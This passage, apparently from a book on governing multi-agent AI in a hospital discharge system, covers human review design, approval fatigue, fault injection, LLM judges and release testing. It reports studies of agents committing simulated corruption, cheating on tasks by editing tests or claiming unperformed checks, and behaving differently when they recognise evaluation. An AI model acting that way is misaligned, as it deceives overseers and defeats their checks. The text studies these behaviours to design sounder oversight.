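| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

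Unexplained halts are those that the scoring couldn't link to a real error, a slightly larger group than the false alarms. Leaving them out makes Maat look better than it should, since a hospital would have to deal with each one, and it reduces the hospital triage comparison to nine pairs of runs. Counting them as complete failures is harsh, because a person could check the handoff and restart the run. Maat's true performance is probably in between and depends on how much staff time a halt takes.

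The causes were ordinary software faults. In 22 cases, Maat carried a record of earlier trouble into a new trial, became stricter, and missed source information that the agents had supplied. In eight, it treated a valid empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as a missing one. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

A contract also can't catch a false statement that breaks none of its rules. Maat would miss the error about the blood thinner in the first chapter unless someone had written a rule comparing the list with the drug chart. Elina advises having a new contract only issue warnings at first. This seems wise, because the hospital could count the false alarms for a few weeks before letting the software stop a discharge.

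### Recommending, authorising and executing

Separation of duties is an old safeguard against fraud and error. For example, the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. For agents, Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. An agent that manages computer systems can draft a change and show what it would do, but the change goes through the same review as one written by a person.

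In the discharge system, the medication agent recommends a list, a doctor authorises it, and an ordinary program writes that exact version into the record. If the agent wrote to the record itself, it could generate a list slightly different from the one the doctor approved. Keeping these steps separate doesn't always require a person, since a rule in the policy gate can authorise a routine booking. The next chapter considers which actions need a person's authorisation.

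Assigning the three duties to three agents does not separate them if the agents share a login, or if the recommending agent can edit the authorising agent's instructions. The separation is also weak if those two agents are copies of one model, since they are likely to miss the same errors.

### Agents in government roles

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested how much the division of authority affects agents' conduct. In its simulations, 21 to 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. The "communist" design concentrated power in an executive with central planning. The "socialist" design had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "US federal" design separated the executive, legislature and courts. The paper doesn't present these designs as models of real countries.

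Six models each completed 8 to 12 runs under each design. An LLM judge checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one such abuse.

| Model | Concentrated power | Parliament and labour bodies | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
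| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that governance structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. This fits the results for GPT-5 mini and Claude, which differ more between designs than between the two models. But across all six models, the failure rate under the parliamentary design ranges from 10% to 100%, so the choice of model matters too. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that capable models can overwhelm any structure, citing Qwen3.5 4B, which also had severe corruption in every run. That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3.5 4B is a small model, and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better.

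The samples are also very small. Claude's 10% rate under the parliamentary design has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 44.5%. The designs differ in their economies and number of agents, as well as in how they divide power. A single bad segment fails a run, so longer transcripts have more chances to fail. On 200 segments that people also rated, the judge found 74% of the corrupt ones, and 82% of the segments it flagged were corrupt. Removing the political labels left the broad pattern unchanged, though that check covered only GPT-5 mini. The paper also claims that light safeguards help in some settings, but it marks its comparison of those safeguards as "not run".

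The design with separated branches had the most formal checks, yet Claude had its worst results with it and GPT-5 mini its second worst. One possible reason is that the simulation described each agent's powers and limits in text but had no policy gate to stop an agent from exceeding them. A hospital that only instructs its medication agent not to authorise prescriptions would be relying on the same arrangement, so it should also withhold the permission to authorise them.

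## Placing human review where it can work

A policy gate can hold an action until a person approves it, but it shouldn't hold every action, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. The hospital has to reserve human review for the actions where it does the most good.

### Four kinds of human oversight

With approval before an action, the agents don't act until a reviewer agrees. With monitoring, the agents act while a person watches and can stop them. With sample review, someone checks a selection of finished runs. The hospital can also keep a decision for people, such as whether a patient is well enough to go home. Agents may then gather information but don't recommend an answer.

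People also supervise agents before the work starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, in which the method affected how many problem actions users faced more than it affected their ability to correct them. This is a reason to set tight permissions first and use reviewers for whatever the permissions let through.

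### A rule for choosing among them

For each type of action, the hospital can ask how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, how unusual the case is and how much time they would have. The first of these rules that fits then applies:

1. If a mistake could do serious harm and the decision depends on judgement more than on facts in the record, a person makes the decision.
2. If a mistake could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, or the case is unlike those the hospital has tested, a reviewer approves the action first.
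3. If staff could undo one mistake but repeated mistakes would add up, someone monitors the agents and can stop them.
4. If a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and the case is familiar, the agents act alone and staff check a sample.

Monitoring works only if the person has enough time:

time to notice + time to stop < time until harm

Staff have days to notice a wrong appointment that is two weeks away. A letter reaches the family doctor in seconds, too fast for someone watching to stop it. If the hospital holds each letter in an outbox for two hours, staff can withdraw a bad one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, similarly suggests making mistakes recoverable so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

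The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, recommends that software refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available. In a hospital, a refusal can also do harm, for example if a patient needs a new drug that evening. Every action under the second rule therefore needs a deadline and a named substitute for the reviewer.

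IMDA also describes how the software company Dayos sorts the requests its IT support agent receives. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent alone handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own account and gives no error rates, but it shows the sorting is feasible.

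The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The blood thinner stayed on the list, so a rule that exempted unchanged drugs from human review would have missed the error. A conflict with the drug chart is a better trigger for review.

### How much review the staff can do

If a person approves all three actions in each of the day's 200 runs, at two minutes each, the work takes

3 × 200 × 2 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours a day.

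Suppose the staff have ten hours a day for review. If they spend two minutes on each request, they finish 300 of the day's 600, and after five days 1,500 are waiting while patients occupy beds they no longer need. More likely, the reviewers speed up to one minute each. No queue forms and the process appears to work, but each request gets only half the review time it needs.

Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation and warn that it can exist long before a failure gets past a reviewer. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down or pause less important agents, or the institution should add reviewers.

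The hospital can also apply the four rules and calculate again:

| Action | Number a day | Review | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list with no warnings | 170 | A doctor approves it | 2 | 340 |
| Medication list with a warning, such as a conflict with the drug chart | 30 | A doctor checks the sources and approves it | 4 | 120 |
| Letter that doesn't match the approved list | 15 | A reviewer approves or corrects it | 2 | 30 |
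| Other letters | 185 | Sent after two hours; staff check 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Appointments | 200 | Automatic, with alerts for unusual activity; staff check 5 | 2 | 10 |

The total is 510 minutes, or eight and a half hours, which leaves an hour and a half for busy days. The number of approvals falls from 600 to 215, and the riskiest lists get twice as much review time as before.

Only a doctor can do 460 of the 510 minutes of work. The work also arrives unevenly. If half the medication lists arrive between 10 a.m. and noon, doctors have 230 minutes of work to do in 120 minutes, so two of them have to be available at once.

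The drawback of the redesign is that nobody approves most letters or any appointments. Checking five appointments a day finds common faults but is slow to find rare ones. If 1% of appointments were wrong, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including a wrong one on any one day, and a 63% chance over 20 days.

### Why reviewers stop noticing mistakes

Psychologists studied this problem in older kinds of automation long before language models, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. People who supervise a reliable system gradually monitor it less. They may also accept its recommendation instead of looking for evidence of their own, which is called automation bias. Lisanne Bainbridge described a further irony, that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails. A related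 problem is approval fatigue, where repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approving becomes a reflex.

Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden fault that passed the provided checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't reveal much. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

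Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in everyday use, people approve 97% of this coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes the same pattern. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

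An automatic check using a language model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Combining the check with the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was removing most of the requests. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, whereas a doctor signing a real patient's medication list has more reason to read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the check.

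People push back more when they have a real decision to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users surely changed their minds rather than caught an error. Still, reviewing a whole plan once may be more useful than approving many small steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews among the most practical forms of oversight. Reviewing the plan can't replace approving the medication list, though, because the list doesn't exist yet when the doctor sees the plan.

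Experienced users also move away from approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to monitoring. Monitoring is reasonable for code, where developers can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be a bad way to review changes to medication lists.

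In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more skill at the underlying task fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents didn't help. By analogy, someone who reviews medication lists needs to know medicines and keep that knowledge fresh. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of the work for people. For example, pharmacists could prepare four lists a day without seeing the agents' drafts, which would take about an hour at 15 minutes per list. Comparing their lists with the agents' drafts would also show how often the agents are wrong.

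### What a reviewer needs to see

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file name is ordinary.

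They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed different groups different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
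| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably also more alert than hospital staff would be, because half the requests they saw were unsafe.

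For the blood thinner, the doctor's screen might show this:

| Item | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Original request | Prepare this patient's discharge for today |
| Proposed action | List apixaban 5 mg twice daily as "continue" |
| Consequence | The patient restarts a drug last given four days ago |
| Evidence | Links to the admission note from day 1 and the drug chart, with the last dose on day 3 |
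| Disagreement | The agent using the notes proposes "continue"; the agent using the chart proposes "stop" |
| How to reverse it | Withdraw the list before the patient leaves; after that, telephone the patient and the family doctor |

An orchestrator that has to produce one list will normally pick one answer, so the disagreement is easy to lose. The hospital has to require the orchestrator to report both answers.

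Reassuring summaries can make reviewers more confident in wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and put a green tick beside those the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right, some with this display and some with the ordinary log. Accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% without it. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. In the hospital, a tick should appear only when separate software has checked that the requirement was met.

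### Why several agents' records are hard to read

Suppose the doctor wants to know why apixaban is on the list. The orchestrator's log contains four completed tasks. The record-reading agent's log lists the notes it opened but doesn't flag that the note from day three isn't among them. The medication agent's log shows that it used the summary correctly. Each log looks fine by itself, so the doctor can find the error only by comparing the list of opened notes with the full patient record.

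Reid and colleagues explain that the planning and discussion behind a decision are spread over several agents and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain. Even a careful reader can draw a false conclusion from one agent's log. A participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read that an agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained two. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, when a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the statement of consequences. The statement, though the better arrangement, made no difference in the cases most like a chain of agents, but 30 requests is a small sample.

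Reid and colleagues recommend attaching a short, readable header to every handoff, listing the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. They also recommend giving reviewers a diagram of how information moved between agents. They suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished runs, then measuring how long this takes and which handoffs the reviewers miss. If a pharmacist needs 40 minutes to trace one drug, they can't do it during a two-minute approval.

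### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The hospital can measure how well its reviewers perform by adding lists with known errors to their queue. Suppose it plants 40 over a month, about two each working day. Reviewers know that some lists are tests but not which ones. Software blocks every planted list after the reviewer decides, so that none reaches a patient.

If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. This interval is too wide to detect small changes. A drop to 24 out of 40 the next month could easily be chance. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

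In the earlier example where each step was right 98% of the time, about 19 discharges a day had a fault. If a reviewer checked all of those discharges and the faults were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer would still miss between three and eight a day.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones. An absurd dose is easy to spot, while a drug that should have been taken off the list looks like every other entry. The hospital also has to count how often reviewers reject correct lists, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. One group works out the right answers with plenty of time, and the hospital compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

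Tests probably won't keep people alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reminder can wear off almost at once.

Between tests, the hospital can watch for signs that review is failing. IMDA recommends tracking response times, how often reviewers reject or change an action, and reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Reid and colleagues add the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour. Each sign can have an innocent explanation:

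| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend only a few seconds on each request | The requests are simple | Time a careful check of the same requests |
| Reviewers refuse almost nothing | The agents rarely make mistakes | Have someone else recheck a sample of approvals |
| One reviewer approves far more than the others | That reviewer gets easier cases | Give several reviewers the same cases |
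| A long queue suddenly clears | More staff came on duty | Compare approvals per hour with the rota |

For example, if rechecking shows that 5% of the agents' lists are wrong, careful reviewers should refuse about ten of the 200 they review each day. If they refuse only one, they are approving most of the faulty lists.

### Authority to stop the agents

A reviewer who can only refuse the next action can't do much about an agent that keeps proposing bad ones. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect and switch to manual work.

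The hospital could let any nurse stop one patient's run and let the pharmacist on duty suspend the medication agent for everyone, while only the system owner can restart it. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay, while a faulty restart can injure someone. For the same reason, the pharmacist shouldn't have to prove there is a fault before suspending the agent.

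This authority is of little use if the hospital can't manage without the agents. If the pharmacist suspends the medication agent at noon with 80 discharges left, and each list takes 15 minutes to prepare by hand, the staff face 20 hours of extra work. The pharmacist will feel that pressure when deciding whether to suspend the agent. The hospital should decide in advance which patients can wait and who will help with the rest.

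### When approval is only a formality

There is a strong case that human approval often protects the institution more than the patient. A hospital can easily add an approval button and describe the system as supervised, perhaps partly to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If the doctor has a minute per list and sees only the agents' summary, the button will stop few errors, but the doctor's name will still appear in the log beside each one, and blame tends to fall on the nearest person. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call it an "illusion of accountability" when people get a log that doesn't help them check the work.

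Human approval can be a real safeguard if the reviewer has the expertise and time to judge the request, can see evidence that doesn't come from the agents, and can refuse or stop the work without being penalised for the delay. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information was associated with fewer than half as many unsafe approvals. Expertise alone isn't enough, since even qualified clinicians sometimes follow harmful advice from software. The hospital also needs results from planted-error tests showing that its reviewers catch mistakes under their normal workload.

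These conditions affect who should answer for a mistake. A doctor who has plenty of time to read a clear warning and ignores it should have to explain that decision. But if the hospital knows from its tests that reviewers miss a quarter of errors and keeps the system running, it has accepted that risk, and the system owner should answer for it. The same applies if the workload leaves doctors one minute for a check that takes two. If the hospital can't find enough doctors to review 200 lists properly, it should use the system for fewer patients.

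## Testing the whole system before release and after changes

Reviewers miss some of the errors in the work they check, so before patients depend on the system, the hospital has to find out how often it makes errors. Testing each agent separately won't show this.

Suppose the hospital tests the record-reading agent by checking that every statement in its summaries has a source in the patient's record. It tests the medication agent on complete summaries written by pharmacists. Both agents pass, but together they can still make the blood-thinner error from the first chapter. The faulty summary would pass the first test because its statement about the drug comes from the admission note, and nobody has tested the medication agent on an incomplete summary.

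*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. It explains that ordinary software testing relies on evidence about the parts and tests of a limited set of interactions, but failures in agent systems often come from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents interact. Methods for testing these combinations are still immature, and Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in areas that other controls depend on.

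### What a system test includes

The hospital should test the exact configuration it will use, with the same model versions, instructions, skills, permissions, search index and policy gate. The gate should stay on during testing because switching it off changes the system being tested.

The test data should be as untidy as real records, with duplicate notes, abbreviations and late corrections. The hospital has to repeat some cases, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Each test should also last several rounds. For example, a doctor might reject the medication list and ask for a new one, or the patient might return a month later, and the agents would then read their own earlier letter. In the gatekeeping study described in the chapter on the knowledge base, Claude Sonnet 5 leaked almost nothing in the first round and far more by the tenth.

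The tests get more realistic, and riskier, as they go on. The hospital should write down the conditions for moving on before it sees any results. These might suit the discharge system:

| Stage | What the hospital does | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Runs each agent alone on cases with agreed answers | Each agent meets its accuracy target and attempts no forbidden action |
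| Handoff tests | Gives each agent the previous agent's real output | Every necessary fact arrives, and software rejects incomplete handoffs |
| Injected faults | Deliberately removes, delays or alters messages and documents | The system recovers from every dangerous fault, or stops and alerts someone |
| Shadow operation | Runs the system on real discharges but blocks all its actions, while staff work as usual | No serious failure in 300 discharges |
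| Limited release | Uses the system on one ward, with a doctor approving every list | No serious failure in another 300 discharges, and reviewers keep up with the work |
| Continued monitoring | Uses the system everywhere, with alerts and sample checks | Any serious failure returns the system to an earlier stage |

A serious failure here is an error that could injure a patient, whether or not a reviewer catches it. Nobody acts on the system's output during shadow operation, so this stage can't show whether doctors will trust a bad list or how the agents respond to a correction. The limited release is still necessary to test both.

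### What happens when engineers break things on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see what the rest of the system does. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that records each model call, tool call and handoff, and can introduce a fault at any of them. The tool can drop or shorten messages, but their experiment tested only delays. They gave two systems 30 programming tasks and ran each task five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay at a model call, and five times with the same delay at a handoff. They then calculated:

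amplification = extra time for the whole run ÷ injected delay

| System | Where the delay was | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Handoff | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev, which imitates a software company | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev, which imitates a software company | Handoff | 59.2 | 6.6 |

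A one-second delay at a handoff made ChatDev's runs almost a minute longer on average. The median is much lower than the mean, which suggests that a minority of runs slowed down far more than the rest. Comparing medians also reverses the order of the two faults, so these results don't show whether handoffs are more sensitive than model calls.

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the slowdown to effects that cascade through later steps. They may be right, but a delay doesn't change what a message contains, and ChatDev's agents can take different steps on each run even without a delay. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the 59 seconds is ordinary variation. The experiment also didn't measure whether the programs worked.

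*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tasks succeeded in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. The most worrying result for a hospital is that when messages arrived with parts missing, the failures they caused usually gave no immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete detection records, this was true of 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages, compared with 20.7% overall and none of those caused by a lost final handoff. A missing message tends to stop the work, but an incomplete one, as in the blood-thinner error, looks normal to the next agent.

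The study also compared three ways of connecting the agents. In two of them, evidence reached the deciding agent by a single route, and only about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. In the third, the deciding agent also received the evidence directly from the agent that had gathered it, and 53% succeeded. Changing the design made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while changing the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%. The failure rates are somewhat inflated because some tasks required the right evidence as well as the right answer. One run with a correct answer, for example, was counted as a failure. A second route didn't help when the fault affected both routes.

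The most harmful fault varied greatly by task. Altered content made 99.6% of shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of coding tasks, so the hospital has to inject faults into its own system rather than rely on someone else's results. It could delete the day-three note from a handoff, put the withdrawn dosing guideline back in the index, or have the calendar accept a booking but report a timeout. An agent that retries after that timeout will book the patient twice.

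### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose shadow operation produces no serious failure in 300 discharges. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

At 200 discharges a day, a 1% rate means two serious failures a day, or about 730 a year. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a serious failure, so ruling out a rate above 0.1%, or one serious failure every five days, takes about 3,000 such runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or three a day.

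Similar cases make the evidence weaker. Patients on one ward share doctors, habits of note-taking and common illnesses, so 20 of them tell the hospital less than 20 patients from different wards. A standard correction is:

effective number of runs = runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The values of ρ below are invented.

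| The 300 clean runs | ρ | Effective runs | Upper limit | Serious failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated patients | 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 20 patients from each of 15 wards | 0.05 | 154 | 1.9% | 4 |
| 60 patients, five runs each | 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 60 patients, five runs each | 1 | 60 | 4.9% | 10 |

The hospital can't measure ρ for serious failures directly because it has none to compare. It can estimate ρ from minor faults, or be cautious and count patients instead of runs. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling tasks rather than individual runs to calculate their confidence intervals.

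Repeating a case is still useful for finding errors that appear only in some runs. Suppose the system gets one particular patient wrong in one run out of ten. A single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and five tests still have a 59% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The hospital can't repeat every case that many times, so it makes sense to use many different patients to estimate the overall error rate, and to repeat a few dangerous cases, such as a stopped blood thinner, dozens of times.

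These limits apply only to patients like those in the test. Three hundred error-free discharges from surgical wards provide very little evidence about how the system will perform on the children's ward.

### Using language models as judges

If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check a run, checking 300 runs takes 75 hours and checking 3,000 takes 750. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge for much of the checking. A judge can compare a letter with the approved list, or read a log for signs that an agent reported a check it never made. Ordinary software should handle exact comparisons, such as whether two doses match.

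LLM judges do best when the answer is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems where cheating was easy, for instance by editing the tests. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little. It is much less clear whether a patient with a recent bleed should restart apixaban (the chapter on healthcare covers a clinical test of such judges).

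A judge may also make the same mistakes as the system. In their study of correlated errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that when one model grades another, shared errors affect the grades. In the discharge system, a judge that reads only the faulty summary and the finished letter will find that they agree. The judge also needs the drug chart, and should preferably be a model from a different company.

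Calibrating a judge means comparing its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its automated cheating monitor on examples that people had identified, to estimate how many cases it missed, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases.

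Suppose pharmacists label 240 lists produced by the discharge system, 40 with faults and 200 without. The judge catches 32 of the 40 (80%) and wrongly flags 10 of the 200 (5%). The hospital can then correct the judge's count:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 12% of new runs, the estimated failure rate is (12 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about 9%. This correction is useless for rare failures, because false alarms far outnumber the real failures flagged. In 1,000 runs with 10 serious failures, the judge would flag eight of the failures and about 50 sound runs. Using the judge still saves work, since pharmacists can check about 58 runs instead of 1,000. But it would miss two failures, so the hospital should also have people check some unflagged runs.

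The missed cases also raise the upper limit in the zero-failure calculation. If the judge screens 3,000 runs and pharmacists find nothing serious among those it flags, the limit is 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.8), or 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. Even 0.125% may be too low, because with only 40 faulty lists, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 65% to 90%. The labelled faults should also come from the system's own mistakes, because artificial ones may be easier for the judge to spot.

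### Whether agents behave the same way outside tests

Models increasingly recognise tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those runs. In Anthropic's own audits of the model, 43% of transcripts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

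Models can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and notes that the tests and real cases were approximately matched.

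The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose did. The hospital could easily cause the same confusion with a test record that contains an oddly placed line saying "do not restart apixaban". An agent may dismiss that line as an attack, although it would obey the same line in a real doctor's note.

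peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite effect. In one task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. It was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Tests are still useful for choosing between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. To estimate the absolute failure rate, the hospital should rely more on shadow operation, where the patients and records are real. Actions blocked during shadow operation still need believable responses, because a simulated calendar that accepts every appointment instantly could reveal that the system is being tested.

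How often an agent cheats depends greatly on the choice of model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which agents could get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the discharge system, an agent might cheat by marking the drug chart as checked without opening it.

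The hospital can't multiply 0.8% by 200 discharges to predict how often its system will cheat, because the test scenarios offer an opportunity to cheat and most discharges may not. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's test, while IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 11% on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, and peralice reports about 30% on a third test. A model with a rate above 50% is a poor candidate for unsupervised work, but even a model with a low rate needs testing in the hospital's own system.

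### Which changes require which tests

A test result applies to one configuration, and configurations change constantly. Research offers little help here. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices, in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes, and how it will test them, in advance. A hospital can do something similar for its own system:

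| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including a vendor's update | Every stage, from component tests to limited release |
| An agent's instructions | That agent's tests, the handoffs into and out of it, related injected faults, and shadow operation |
| Skill | The admission tests for skills, then handoff and whole-system tests for every workflow that uses it |
| Document set | Searches on the affected topics, including a check that withdrawn versions stay out, and whole-system cases that depend on them |
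| Permission | Attempts at allowed and forbidden actions, injected faults, and whole-system cases that use the permission |

A new model needs the most testing because it can change every agent's behaviour at once. The hospital should specify an exact model version in its settings and run the same small set of test cases every day in case the vendor changes something without notice. If the judge's model changes, the hospital needs to recalibrate the judge. Even removing a permission needs testing, because it can hide information an agent needs, such as the seven-day limit in the psychiatric note.

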